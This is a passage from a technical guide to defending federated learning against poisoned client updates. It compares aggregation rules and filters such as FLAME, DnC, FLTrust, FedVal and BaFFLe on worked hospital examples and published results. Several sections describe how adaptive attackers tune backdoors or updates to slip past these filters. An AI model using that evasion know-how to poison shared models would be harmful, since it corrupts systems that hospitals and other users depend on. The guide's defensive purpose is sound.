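where τ is the largest distance allowed. Suppose the previous result was 0.9 and τ is 0.5. The six honest values differ from 0.9 by −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so they stay as they are. The seventh differs by −10.9, which becomes −0.5. The differences now add up to 0.1, and a seventh of that is 0.014, so the new result is 0.914.

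Centred clipping did better here than clipping at 1.5 because v was already close to the honest values. If v starts far from them, the server may have to repeat the step several times. Each pass takes about as much computation as norm clipping. The rule discards only the part of a difference that exceeds τ. The published proof covers up to 10% bad clients, so it applies to two out of twenty but not to one out of seven.

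Karimireddy and colleagues also studied a bad client that makes only small changes, always in the same direction. In a single round, such a change can look like the ordinary variation between honest clients. They proved that any rule that ignores past rounds can leave the model with an error that further training never removes. Such rules include the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum and Bulyan.

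With momentum, each client sends a running average of its own updates. If the average keeps 90% of its old value each round and takes 10% from the new update, it covers roughly the last ten rounds. Random variation between honest clients then shrinks to about a third, while a steady push in one direction keeps its size and becomes easier to limit. In tests on small photographs, momentum generally improved every rule tested for combining updates.

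*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) describes momentum as the leading approach, but points out a difficulty when the set of bad clients changes: a client's running average may still include its earlier bad updates after it returns to honest behaviour. Momentum also depends on the same clients returning, so it suits hospitals much better than phones that take part once.

### What the guarantees cover

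The proofs behind these rules make two kinds of promise. One is a limit on how far the result can be from the average of the honest updates in a single round. *Fixing by Mixing* gives such a limit for its version of Krum: the squared error is at most

6 · (1 + f / (m − 2f))

times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own mean. For the seven hospitals, the factor is 7.2 and the average squared distance is 0.0167. The result is therefore within 0.35 of 1.0, whatever the seventh hospital sends. With twenty clients, the factor is 6.3 if one is bad and 33 if nine are bad. So a rule can tolerate almost half the clients on paper and still protect the model poorly when that many are bad.

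Limiting how far the combined update can be from the average of the honest updates does not ensure that it has the right direction, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, their review of attacks and defences. If the honest updates averaged 0.1 instead of 1.0, with the same spread, the same limit would allow a combined update of −0.25, which has the opposite sign from the honest average.

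The other promise is convergence, meaning that training eventually settles. Blanchard and colleagues prove that with Krum, the model reaches a region where further training would change it little. Their proof assumes that the true update, the one perfect data would give, is much larger than the typical difference between it and an honest client's update. With twenty clients and one attacker, the true update must be about 6.5 times as large as that difference. Near the end of training, the true update shrinks towards zero while the variation between clients remains, so the condition fails.

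Other proofs have conditions or constants that are just as far from practice:

- Yin and colleagues' convergence proof for the median needs more clients than the model has parameters. Twenty hospitals that train a million-parameter network are nowhere near this.
- The bound for centred clipping contains a factor of 4,000. With one bad client in twenty, it allows a squared error 200 times the typical squared distance between two honest updates. Simply using one honest client's update would satisfy a much tighter bound. Karimireddy and colleagues say that they did not try to improve the constant.
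- *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that, under weaker assumptions about the data, the worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a million parameters, that is a factor of 1,000.

An operator can use these results to compare how the rules behave as the number of bad clients grows, but not to predict a hospital model's accuracy. Most of the results also assume that every honest client draws its data from the same distribution, which is not true when one of the clients is a children's hospital.

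None of these proofs rules out backdoors in the final model. Zhang and colleagues describe backdoor attacks whose updates stay within a norm limit, and Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate, open problem.

### What the rules cost when nobody attacks

A robust rule can make the model worse even if every client is honest. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the accuracy of several rules on their CIFAR-10 task, with data that differed between clients. Their results appear to come from training without an attack, because the figure for plain averaging matches their no-attack accuracy, although they don't state this in their table. In the table below, the number of malicious clients each rule tolerates follows from the conditions given above.

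| Rule | Bad clients tolerated out of 20 | Computation grows with | What it discards | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | d·m | nothing | 86.6% |
| Norm clipping | no fixed number | d·m | length beyond C | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | up to 9, depending on β | d·m log m | highest and lowest values | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 3, if it selects 10 updates | d·m² | updates it does not select | 86.2% |
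| Geometric median | 9, with equal weights | d·m per pass | most of the weight of distant updates | 84.6% |
| Median | 9 | d·m log m | all but the middle values | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | 4 | d·m² | whole updates, then outlying values | 81.1% |
| Krum | 8 | d·m² | all updates but one | 46.9% |
| Centred clipping | 2 | d·m per pass | distance beyond τ | not included |

Krum's loss of almost 40 points is far larger than any other. It built each new model from only one of the 25 client updates in a round. Multi-Krum uses the same scores but combines more updates, and it lost only 0.4 points, which suggests that most of Krum's loss came from using so few.

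Norm clipping and the trimmed mean were as accurate as plain averaging, but this result comes from one image task with one set of settings. A lower clipping limit or a larger β could have reduced accuracy.

The loss of accuracy can be much larger when some kinds of example are rare. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with sixteen honest clients and made each digit half as common as the one before. The median and the geometric median reached only 75% accuracy, which was the combined share of the two most common digits. Most updates in each round came from those two digits, so the rules treated the others as outliers. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem.

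The test was deliberately severe, because each client computed its update from a single image. A hospital that trains on thousands of X-rays sends an update averaged over many kinds of patient. The result is still a reason to be cautious about using the median when the model has to learn rare findings.

### Choosing a rule

Norm clipping is the sensible default for phones. It doesn't require an estimate of the number of bad clients, and in Shejwalkar and colleagues' simulations it did about as well as rules that take more computation. The operator should combine clipping with the cap on each client's data. Krum and Bulyan are a poor fit because their computation grows with the square of the number of clients.

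For the federation of twenty hospitals, where the threat statement allows for one bad member, the trimmed mean is a better starting point. If the server drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter, it still averages the other eighteen. Trimming can remove an extreme value completely, whereas norm clipping would keep part of it. If the hospitals can't agree on how many members might be bad, they can use the median, which doesn't require that number but is somewhat less accurate.

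The geometric median is worth considering when hospitals differ greatly in size, because it accounts for their weights. It is safe only if no hospital, or group of hospitals that might act together, holds half or more of the total weight. The operator can check this from the capped example counts before training starts.

Centred clipping with momentum is the method best suited to countering a slow, steady push by a hospital that takes part in every round. The operator should not rely on it if more than 10% of the hospitals may be sending bad updates, because the published proof does not cover higher percentages.

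There is little reason to use Krum on its own in either kind of federation. Multi-Krum makes sense when the operator wants to accept or reject whole updates, for example so that staff can ask an excluded hospital what happened. Bulyan makes sense when the main worry is a large change hidden in a few parameters and there are enough clients to meet its requirement.

Before turning on one of these rules, the operator can train once with plain averaging and once with the rule, using clients believed to be honest, and compare the accuracy at each hospital. Overall accuracy could stay the same while accuracy at the children's hospital falls. If that happens, a higher clipping limit or less trimming may help, though either would also give a bad client more influence on the model.

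## Scoring updates and removing the suspicious ones

A filter tries to identify which updates are harmful, which most rules for combining updates do not. It can remove a harmful update entirely, and in a hospital federation the operator can see which hospital to contact. The filters below need only what clients send, sometimes over several rounds. Other filters also need a small trusted dataset on the server.

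Each filter relies on an assumption about how harmful updates differ from honest ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to design harmful updates that pass the filter, and an honest client with unusual data may have its updates removed.

### Scoring by length

Suppose seven hospitals send updates of length 4.0, 4.2, 4.4, 4.5, 4.6, 5.0 and 9.0. A common outlier test counts how many standard deviations each value lies from the mean and flags anything above 3. The mean is 5.1 and the standard deviation is about 1.75, so the longest update scores only 2.2 and passes. That update raised both the mean and the standard deviation, which lowered its score. The highest possible score among n clients is (n − 1)/√n, so with seven clients no update can score above 2.27, however long it is.

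The median works better. It is 4.5, and the seven lengths differ from it by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 4.5. The median of these differences, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 0.3. The score is

|length − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations when the data follow a bell curve. The longest update scores 4.5 / 0.445, or about 10, far above the usual threshold of 3. The next highest score is 1.1.

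This method assumes that more than half of the lengths come from honest clients and that attackers send unusually long or short updates. It does not detect a change of direction, so an update of length 4.6 that pushed the model the opposite way from all the others would still score 0.2.

### Innocent reasons for a high score

The hospital with the longest update may have trained for two passes over its data instead of one. If both passes move the model in much the same direction, the update is about twice as long, or 9.0 instead of 4.5. A larger dataset or a larger step size can have a similar effect. New patients or a new scanner can change an update's direction as well as its length.

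The server should recalculate any limit on the length of updates every round, because honest updates change during training. Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kick Bad Guys Out!* that honest updates vary widely in early rounds, when the model still has random parameters. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) found in *FLAME*, on three datasets, that honest updates became shorter as training went on. A fixed limit would therefore be too strict at first and too loose later.

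The operator can remove some of these differences by telling each hospital how many training steps to run. It could also ask the hospitals how many steps they ran and adjust for their answers, but the server cannot verify those numbers.

### FLAME: direction, length and noise

Nguyen and colleagues designed FLAME to stop backdoors. In each round, the server takes these steps:

1. It measures the angle between every pair of client models as a cosine distance, which is 0 for the same direction and 1 for a right angle.
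2. It runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points that lie close together and marks the rest as outliers. FLAME requires a group to contain more than half of the clients, so there can be only one, and the server excludes everyone outside it.
3. It measures the length of every update, including the excluded ones, and takes the median.
4. It shortens any remaining update that is longer than this median.
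5. It averages the remaining updates with equal weights, however much data the clients report.
6. It adds random noise to every parameter of the new model, in proportion to the median length.

In the seven-hospital example, the limit is 4.5. If all seven updates passed the direction check, the server would halve the update of length 9.0 and slightly shorten those of 4.6 and 5.0. Some honest clients lose a little influence this way in every round, even without an attack.

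The three defences target different backdoors. A strongly trained backdoor tends to change an update's direction, and a scaled-up one changes its length. A more careful attacker may avoid both, and the noise is meant to blur any backdoor that the other two defences miss.

Removing a backdoor with noise alone damages the model. In a test on network traffic from household devices, with 40 of 100 clients malicious, this required noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 and left accuracy at 54.2%. When updates were filtered and clipped first, a tenth of that noise was enough, and accuracy was 100%.

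The following table shows the results of one backdoor attack on three tasks, with the attack success rate followed by the model's ordinary accuracy. Without an attack, the accuracies were 22.7%, 92.2% and 100%. The first is low because the task is to predict the next word, which is hard.

| Defence | Next word (Reddit) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Device traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 22.6% | 81.9% / 89.8% | 100% / 100% |
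| Krum | 100% / 9.6% | 100% / 56.7% | 100% / 84.0% |
| Median | 0% / 22.0% | 0% / 50.1% | 0% / 87.7% |
| FoolsGold | 0% / 22.5% | 100% / 52.3% | 100% / 99.2% |
| FLAME | 0% / 22.3% | 0% / 91.9% | 0% / 99.8% |

FLAME did less well against a backdoor for rare kinds of photograph. It cut the backdoor's success rate from 42.8% to 4.0%, but accuracy was 79.3%, five points lower than with no defence. That drop is inconsistent with the paper's statement that accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points.

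FLAME assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that most honest models point in similar directions. Its users don't need to know the number of attackers or backdoors. When Nguyen and colleagues raised the malicious share above half, the method failed because most of the updates it kept were malicious.

They also tested attackers who knew the filter and kept their updates close to honest ones. With 80 of 200 clients malicious, the filter alone caught none of them, and the backdoor worked every time. The full method cut the success rate to 0%, but this was due to clipping and noise, and the filter contributed little. About two thirds of the updates the filter accepted were malicious, and about 94% of those it excluded were honest. The paper calls the remaining 5.7% a true positive rate, but by its own definition this is the share of excluded updates that were malicious.

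In the federation of twenty hospitals, FLAME needs a group of at least eleven. The hospitals for adults can easily form one, and FLAME may then exclude the children's hospital in every round. On photographs, the filter stopped detecting poisoned models when each client held mostly one kind of image, although the backdoor still failed and accuracy fell by only about a point. The proof that noise removes backdoors covers only linear models, so the evidence for neural networks comes from experiments.

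### Clients that are too alike

Unlike FLAME, which treats agreement between clients as evidence of honesty, FoolsGold treats very close agreement as evidence that one attacker is running several accounts (a Sybil attack). The server compares the directions of the clients' accumulated updates and gives less weight to those that are too similar. FoolsGold does not need a majority of clients to be honest.

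FoolsGold assumes that fake clients share a goal and that honest clients have visibly different data. The results in the table fit this. FoolsGold stopped the backdoor on Reddit, where every client held a different user's posts. On CIFAR-10, where clients held random samples of the same photographs, the attack succeeded more often than with no defence. Honest clients also resembled each other in that test, and Nguyen and colleagues explain that removing honest updates while missing poisoned ones increases the attackers' share of what remains.

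FoolsGold offers little protection under the hospital federation's threat statement, because a single bad hospital has no partner sending similar updates. It might instead penalise two honest hospitals with very similar patients.

### DnC: the main direction of variation

DnC, short for divide-and-conquer, looks for the direction in which the updates differ most. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), reasoned that an attack on overall accuracy has to pull the average noticeably in some direction, so the attackers should stand out along it. The server proceeds as follows:

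1. It picks a random sample of parameters, 10,000 in the experiments, because the calculation would take too much memory on a full model.
2. It subtracts the clients' average from each sampled parameter.
3. It finds the direction along which the results vary most, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition.
4. It scores each update by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
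5. It removes the highest-scoring updates. The operator sets how many, based on the expected number of attackers.
6. It can repeat this with new samples of parameters and average only the updates that pass every time.

For example, five clients send updates with two parameters each: (1, 0.2), (1, −0.2), (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1) and (1, 2). All the variation is in the second parameter, whose average is 0.4. The scores are 0.04, 0.36, 0.09, 0.25 and 2.56, so the server removes the fifth client if it expects one attacker.

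DnC comes with a guarantee for data from a common distribution. It can separate malicious from honest updates if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the malicious share and σ² limits the variance within each group. If four of twenty hospitals are malicious, the averages must be about 5.5σ apart, compared with about 11σ if only one is. A lone attacker can therefore deviate further before the guarantee applies, although it has less influence on the average.

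Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested the DnC filter with 20% malicious clients, including attackers who knew how it worked and could see every honest update. On CIFAR-10, with similar data at every client, the most damaging attack on DnC lowered accuracy from 67.6% to 61.5%. With the best of the older defences, accuracy fell to 30.8%.

The result was very different on FEMNIST, where the clients' characters come from different people's handwriting. Attackers who could see the honest updates reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%, while those who couldn't reduced it to 73.9%. The paper describes the stronger attack as having limited practical significance, and in a hospital federation one member would not normally see the others' updates. However, the loss of nearly 13 points from the weaker attack is still serious.

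The operator has to tell DnC how many attackers to expect, and DnC removes updates whether or not anyone is attacking. If the operator expects one bad hospital, the server excludes one of the twenty in every round, and the children's hospital is likely to be the one. The experiments covered only attacks on overall accuracy, so they don't show whether DnC stops backdoors.

### Signs and compression footprints

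Some attacks make small changes to many parameters, so that neither the length of an update nor its distance from the others looks unusual. SignGuard looks for these attacks in the signs of the changes. For a random sample of parameters, the server calculates what share each update raises, lowers or leaves unchanged. It groups clients with similar shares and keeps the updates from the largest group. It also checks the length of each update.

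The filter assumes that honest clients form the largest group and that an attack changes the proportion of positive and negative signs. If honest updates raise about 52% of the parameters and a malicious one raises only 40%, the difference is noticeable even if each change is tiny. But if honest updates raise exactly half of the parameters and lower the other half, an update with every sign reversed has the same proportions, so the filter also needs to measure direction.

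*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, September 2026) presents CRAFT, a method that uses compression to look for less obvious differences between updates. Many federations already compress updates to save bandwidth. Compression loses some detail, and how much it loses depends on patterns in the numbers, so malicious updates may compress differently from honest ones.

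The server unpacks each update, puts all of them on a common scale and compresses them again itself, so that clients can't falsify the measurements. It then records five statistics for each update, which together make up the compression footprint: the relative error, the mean squared error, the change in direction, the change in the share of values near zero, and how much smaller the data became. The server rescales these statistics using the median and the MAD but omits the factor 1.4826. The longest update in the earlier example would score 15 that way, so an operator cannot reuse one method's threshold in another without checking the formula.

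CRAFT next looks for the smallest region, centred on one client's footprint, that contains more than half of the clients. If d is a client's distance from the centre divided by the radius of that region, its weight is

1 / (1 + (2d)⁴)

A client at the centre has a weight of 1, one halfway to the edge has 0.5, and one at the edge has 0.06. The server then takes a weighted median of the updates. The method assumes that more than half of the clients are honest and that their footprints are close together, but it does not need the number of attackers as an input.

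Shome and Eiers tested CRAFT with 25 clients, nine of them malicious (36%). They used CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing and shopping records, with similar data at every client. Across six attacks on each dataset, CRAFT had the highest accuracy in seven of the 18 cases and was within 1.7 points of the best in the others. DnC led in eight cases but fell as much as 3.7 points behind in others, even though it was given the number of attackers. So CRAFT's main benefit in these tests was that its accuracy stayed close to the best without using that number.

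The defence-aware test covered only one known attack, whose strength the attackers could tune by trying different values against the full filter. Tuning made little difference on CIFAR-10 and shopping records. On clothing pictures it reduced accuracy more, and the attackers' combined weight rose at times but stayed below 36%. An attacker who designed a new update to imitate an honest footprint could do better. The experiments did not include backdoors.

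CRAFT is designed for clients with similar data. In tests with more varied data, attackers still had less than 2% of the total weight. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much weight an unusual honest client keeps. A children's hospital at twice the radius would get a weight of 0.4%.

### Behaviour over time

When the same clients return each round, the server can compare each client's update with its earlier ones. FLDetector predicts each client's update from earlier rounds and flags clients whose actual updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. It assumes that honest clients' updates change predictably and attackers' do not. Han and colleagues object that FLDetector needs several rounds of history, so it is weak against an attack that starts early. An attacker can also behave consistently, and Shome and Eiers mention a published attack that exploits consistency between rounds.

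The loss-trend method uses much less information. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, January 2026) describes how it works. Each client reports its training loss, a measure of the model's errors on the client's own data, and the server calculates the relative change since the previous round. A fall from 0.80 to 0.72, for example, is a 10% change. A very large change suggests an attack, and almost no change while the loss is still high suggests that the client isn't really training.

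The server gives a flagged client a lower weight for a set number of rounds. Each round without another alarm brings the client closer to full weight.

In the experiment, five clients, one of them malicious, trained for 20 rounds on different mixes of handwritten digits. Accuracy was 84% with the method and 41% with plain averaging. This is weak evidence, partly because the federation was so small. The paper describes an attacker who misreports its loss, but plain averaging doesn't use the reported loss, so a false report alone could not have lowered accuracy to 41%. The paper doesn't explain what else the attacker did.

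The method also assumes that attackers will report a suspicious loss. An attacker who knew the rule could send a harmful update with a smooth, invented series of losses, and the server could not tell. Bhaskar and colleagues do not report a test against such an attacker. The loss trend could still help find accidental faults, such as a hospital's software no longer training.

### Checking for an attack before removing anyone

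DnC excludes clients even when all of them are honest. CustodianFL, from the 2026 workshop paper by Han and colleagues, is designed to avoid this by splitting the decision into two stages.

In the first stage, the server compares each client's model with the previous shared model and with that client's own previous model. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. If every similarity is above a threshold, the server accepts all the updates. If any falls below it, the server moves to the second stage, where it measures how far each client's model is from the previous shared model and removes those whose distance is more than a set number of standard deviations above the mean. To save time, the server examines only one layer of the network in both stages.

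With a threshold of 0.5, the first stage correctly detected whether an attack was under way at least 93% of the time when four of ten clients were malicious. But a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and to turn a layer that far, a client has to change it by at least 87% of its length. The first stage is therefore good at catching drastic changes and unlikely to flag an honest client with unusual data, such as a children's hospital, but a subtle backdoor could pass without triggering the second stage.

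Han and colleagues call the second stage a "3σ rule", after the usual limit of three standard deviations. With ten clients, that limit would never remove anyone, because no score can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. Their default is 0.5 standard deviations. With four of ten clients sending random parameters, this limit removed all 400 malicious updates over 100 rounds and no honest ones, but random parameters are easy to detect. If the first stage raised a false alarm and the scores of ten honest clients followed a bell curve, the same limit would remove about three of them.

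The researchers tested the method on handwriting, photographs and Shakespeare's plays, mostly with ten clients and 10% to 40% of them malicious. Accuracy stayed close to the level without an attack. They also built a version to protect against attackers who know the defence. It compares clients with an estimate from the current round instead of the previous shared model, which attackers also receive. This version did well with 40% malicious clients, but the paper does not describe what those attackers did, so the result is hard to judge.

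CustodianFL also lets clients check that the server ran the filter. The server produces a zero-knowledge proof, which confirms a calculation without revealing its private inputs. Producing a proof took 33 to 100 seconds, depending on the model, and checking it took three milliseconds. The proof shows that the server followed the rule, but an honest hospital may still disagree with the result.

### What to do with a high score

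Excluding suspicious updates is the clearest response, but it works better when the clients are phones than when they are hospitals, because repeatedly excluding a hospital can remove an entire group of patients from the training data.

Lowering a suspicious update's weight keeps some of its information. If the hospital with the longest of the seven updates has a weight of 0.1 and the other six have a weight of 1, its share of the average falls from 14.3% to 1.6%. An attacker can undo this by sending an update ten times as long, so the server should also limit length or use a weighted median, as CRAFT does, but the loss-trend method does neither.

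When the same clients return, a lower reputation extends a client's penalty into later rounds, which makes it harder for an attacker to alternate between good and bad updates. This can be unfair to an honest hospital, which may keep a low weight for several rounds after it fixes a software setting.

Holding an update for review works best for hospitals when its high score has a plausible innocent cause. The operator can leave the update of length 9.0 out of the current round and ask how many passes the hospital ran. If it ran two, it can retrain from the current model with one pass. If its data have changed, the operator needs to find out whether the new updates help or harm the shared model, and cannot tell this from their length and direction.

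## Testing what an update does to the model

The server can test whether an update helps or harms the model by applying it. In the federation of twenty hospitals, it can add one hospital's update to the shared model, run the result on X-rays with known diagnoses and count the mistakes. This requires a reference dataset, a small set of labelled examples trusted to be clean. A reference dataset used only for scoring is also called a validation set.

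These tests don't require most clients to be honest. If fifteen of the twenty hospitals sent harmful updates, a filter that looks for the largest group would accept them, but those updates would still cause more mistakes on the server's correctly labelled X-rays. However, the result depends heavily on which X-rays the server holds.

### FLTrust: comparing clients with a trusted update

In the method that Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, propose, the server trains alongside the clients. Each round, it trains the current model on its reference dataset, just as a client would, and obtains an update of its own, Δ₀. It then handles the clients' updates as follows:

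1. It calculates the cosine between each client's update and Δ₀. This is the client's weight, wₖ, and a negative cosine becomes a weight of 0.
2. It rescales each client's update to the length of Δ₀.
3. It takes the weighted average of the rescaled updates:

(1 / Σ wₖ) · Σ wₖ · (‖Δ₀‖ / ‖Δₖ‖) · Δₖ

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's own update is (3, 4), which has length 5. Three clients send updates:

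| Client's update | Weight | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 1 | (3, 4) |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | (5, 0) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (4, −3) |

The weighted sum is (3, 4) + 0.6 × (5, 0) = (6, 4). Dividing by the total weight of 1.6 gives a combined update of (3.75, 2.5).

The third client has no influence, but it may be honest. Its update is at right angles to the server's, so it neither helps nor harms the model much on the server's examples. A client that is learning something the server's data lacks could send such an update. For example, if all the server's X-rays show adults, the client might be the children's hospital.

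Rescaling also lengthens short updates, so (0.3, 0.4) would become (3, 4). Cao and colleagues reason that short updates are more likely to be honest. But an honest hospital whose model has almost stopped improving may send a short update that is mostly random variation, which the server would then amplify.

The server leaves its own update out of the average because a small reference dataset may not represent the clients' data. In a test on handwritten digits, the error rate under an attack designed for the method was 94% when Cao and colleagues included the server's update and 6% when they left it out.

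FLTrust can be used without knowing the number of attackers, and with 20% malicious clients its error rate stayed within four percentage points of plain averaging without an attack. But the server in those tests had 100 reference examples drawn at random from the clients' own data, which a real server could not obtain. The table shows FLTrust's accuracy when one class was too common in the reference dataset, for small photographs (CIFAR-10) and for images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer. The attackers in these tests knew how the method worked.

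| Share of the reference dataset from one class | Photographs, no attack | Photographs, attack | Tissue, no attack | Tissue, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the clients' data | 82% | 80% | 90% | 87% |
| 40% | 82% | 73% | 89% | 86% |
| 60% | 79% | 32% | 87% | 11% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 87% | 11% |

On the tissue images, a badly skewed reference dataset did little harm when all clients were honest, but it removed the method's protection against attacks. An operator who tested the method only with honest clients would have seen 87% accuracy and had no reason to suspect a problem.

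The method has a proven limit on the model's error that holds for any number of malicious clients. Like most proofs for robust rules, this one assumes that all the data, here including the reference examples, come from the same distribution. The limit also grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to reference examples. With a million parameters and 100 examples, that factor is 100, so the proof guarantees little for a real network.

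### FedVal: scoring each client on every label

FLTrust still scores an update by its direction. In *FedVal*, Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) instead run each client's model on a validation set and measure its loss separately for each label. They report that attacks on a few important parameters can get past defences based on cosine similarity.

An older method, loss function-based rejection, also runs every client's model on the server's data and removes the ones with the highest loss. Valadi and colleagues call it one of the stronger defences, but Cao and colleagues cite its inventors' finding that it is ineffective in many cases. The operator has to decide how many clients to remove. FedVal avoids that decision by using the losses to weight the clients' updates.

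With the published settings, a client's score for label k is

9 + 3 · bₖ · (average loss on k − client's loss on k) / Dₖ

where the average is over all clients in the round and Dₖ is the mean absolute deviation, a measure of how widely the losses vary. The factor bₖ is 1 for most labels and larger for labels on which the model does badly. The server adds up the scores for all labels, plus a similar one for the overall loss, and uses the total as the client's weight.

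Suppose the average loss on pneumonia is 0.50 and D is 0.10. With b = 1, an average client scores 9, a client with a loss of 0.40 scores 12, and one with a loss of 0.80 scores 0. If the model's loss on pneumonia is 1.5 times its loss across all labels, b starts at 1.5³, or about 3.4, and the client with a loss of 0.40 scores about 19. A hospital that improves the model on one of its weak labels can therefore get about twice the average score for that label. The server also tries several values for the exponent each round and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss.

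This can help an unusual client that most filters would penalise. In one test on CIFAR-10, 70% of the clients had no examples of two of the ten classes. Most of the methods compared had almost no accuracy on those two classes, but FedVal learned them. On handwritten characters, its accuracy on the less common lowercase letters was 53%, compared with 32% for plain averaging. The children's hospital could also benefit, but only if the server had labelled X-rays of children and scored them separately.

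With FedVal, the model also kept learning when 80% of the clients were malicious. Valadi and colleagues recommend at least ten validation examples per class. In their tests, one example per class was enough to stop an untargeted attack, but stopping a targeted attack took 75 examples, an average of 7.5 per class.

The FedVal paper calls its targeted attack a backdoor, but the attack had no hidden trigger. The attackers relabelled all their pictures of horses as deer, so any validation set with horses in it would reveal the damage. The result is good evidence that FedVal works against swapped labels, but it doesn't show that FedVal can detect a hidden trigger, such as a mark in the corner of an X-ray.

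The scores also depend on averages, which one client with a very large loss could distort. The usual loss for classifiers has no upper limit unless the software imposes one, so an operator should set a cap. Valadi and colleagues consider this distortion mostly irrelevant for classifiers, but they assume that the loss is already limited.

### Letting the server's data teach the model

Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, use the server's data both to filter updates and to train the shared model. The server first estimates how much each update would reduce its own loss:

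score = Δₖ · s − 0.1 · ‖Δₖ‖²

Here s is the direction that reduces the server's loss fastest, and the first term multiplies the matching entries of s and the update, then adds the products. If s is (3, 4), the three updates from the FLTrust example score 40, 12.5 and −2.5. The second term penalises length, so an update of (30, 40) would score 0 even though it points in the best direction.

The server removes the lowest-scoring half of the updates and takes the geometric median of the rest. It then limits the length of the result and trains the model a little further on its own data. In the experiments, 20 clients took part in each round. If 12 were malicious and the filter worked perfectly, the 10 remaining updates would come from two malicious clients and eight honest ones, a mix that the geometric median can handle.

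The server's data were deliberately poor. The server had 900 images made from a computer font for the handwritten characters, and 900 pictures from another collection for the photographs. That collection contained no frogs, although frogs were one of the ten classes. Training on these images alone gave an accuracy of about 22%. The next table shows the accuracy for different shares of malicious clients when the data varied strongly between clients.

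| Method | Characters: 0% | 30% | 60% | Photographs: 0% | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median only | 85.0% | 81.5% | 4.8% | 71.4% | 61.4% | 11.8% |
| With filter | 84.1% | 67.1% | 2.2% | 67.4% | 52.0% | 11.8% |
| With server training | 84.9% | 81.7% | 7.8% | 71.1% | 61.5% | 12.6% |
| With both | 83.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 67.8% | 64.7% | 44.6% |

Neither addition helped much by itself, and the filter alone made the results worse at 30%, partly because it also removed honest updates. Together they protected the model when most clients were malicious. Without an attack, they lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on characters and 3.6 on photographs, because the server always discards half of the updates.

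Another filter in the same study rejected any update that pointed away from the direction favored by the server's own data. In one setting with no attackers, accuracy on characters fell from about 85% to 61%. Mai and colleagues explain that the server's training had brought the model to a point that suited the server's examples, and the filter then rejected the client updates that would have moved it past that point.

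The attackers in these experiments either reversed their updates or changed their labels. The study did not test backdoors or attackers who adapted to the filter.

### BaFFLe: asking clients to vote

The server may have no children's X-rays, but the children's hospital has thousands. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, use such data by asking clients to check the new shared model. Because they check only the combined model, the method also works when privacy protection hides the individual updates. Each round has four steps:

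1. The server combines the updates and sends the new model to a random group of clients, along with about 20 recently accepted models.
2. Each of these clients runs the models on its own data and calculates the error rate for every class.
3. The client compares the latest change in error rates with the changes in earlier rounds, and votes to reject the new model if the latest change is unusual.
4. If enough clients vote to reject it, the server discards the round and returns to the previous model.

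In the test on photographs, a backdoor made the model label cars in front of a striped background as birds. None of the ten voters had such pictures, so they could notice only side effects on other images. When rejection required five votes, the voters missed no attacks and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of honest rounds. When the server did the same check alone with its own data, it also missed no attacks but wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of honest rounds.

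The paper describes three attacks in each of five runs per setting. Even with no misses in those 15 attempts, the true miss rate could be as high as about 18%. The number of earlier models also mattered, since the voters missed every attack on handwritten characters when they had only ten.

Andreina and colleagues then tested an attacker who tuned the backdoor to avoid side effects on the attacker's own data. The voters missed 11% of these attacks in one of three settings and none in the other two. The server alone missed a third of them in two of the three settings. Voting has an advantage because an attacker can't check for side effects on images that other clients keep private.

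But some voters may be malicious, and they can approve a poisoned model or reject a clean one to stop training. Andreina and colleagues estimate that ten voters can include about three malicious ones if half of the honest voters fail to notice an attack. Only three or four of the seven honest voters would then reject a poisoned model. Requiring five rejections would let the model through, while requiring only three would let the malicious voters block any round, so the operator has almost no room to choose a safe threshold.

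Drawing voters at random doesn't guarantee a safe group either. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, about 11% of random groups of ten contain four or more of them. If ten are malicious, the figure is 0.8%, or about eight groups in 1,000 rounds.

Rejecting a round also discards the honest updates in it and doesn't identify the client at fault. If all twenty hospitals take part every time and one always sends a backdoor, voters who judged perfectly would reject every round and the model would never improve. When the server can see individual updates, the operator could leave out one hospital at a time and repeat the vote, but the voters would have up to twenty more models to check. In the normal procedure, each selected client already downloads about 200 megabytes of earlier models, or about 20 with compression.

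### Looking inside a model for a backdoor

The server can also examine how a client's model responds to artificial inputs. DeepSight, a defence against backdoors, looks for unusual activations, the numbers a network's layers produce as it processes an input. *Venomancer* (2024), a paper on backdoor attacks, describes a version in which the server feeds 20,000 random inputs to the models and measures the output layer's activations, repeating this with three different sets of random inputs.

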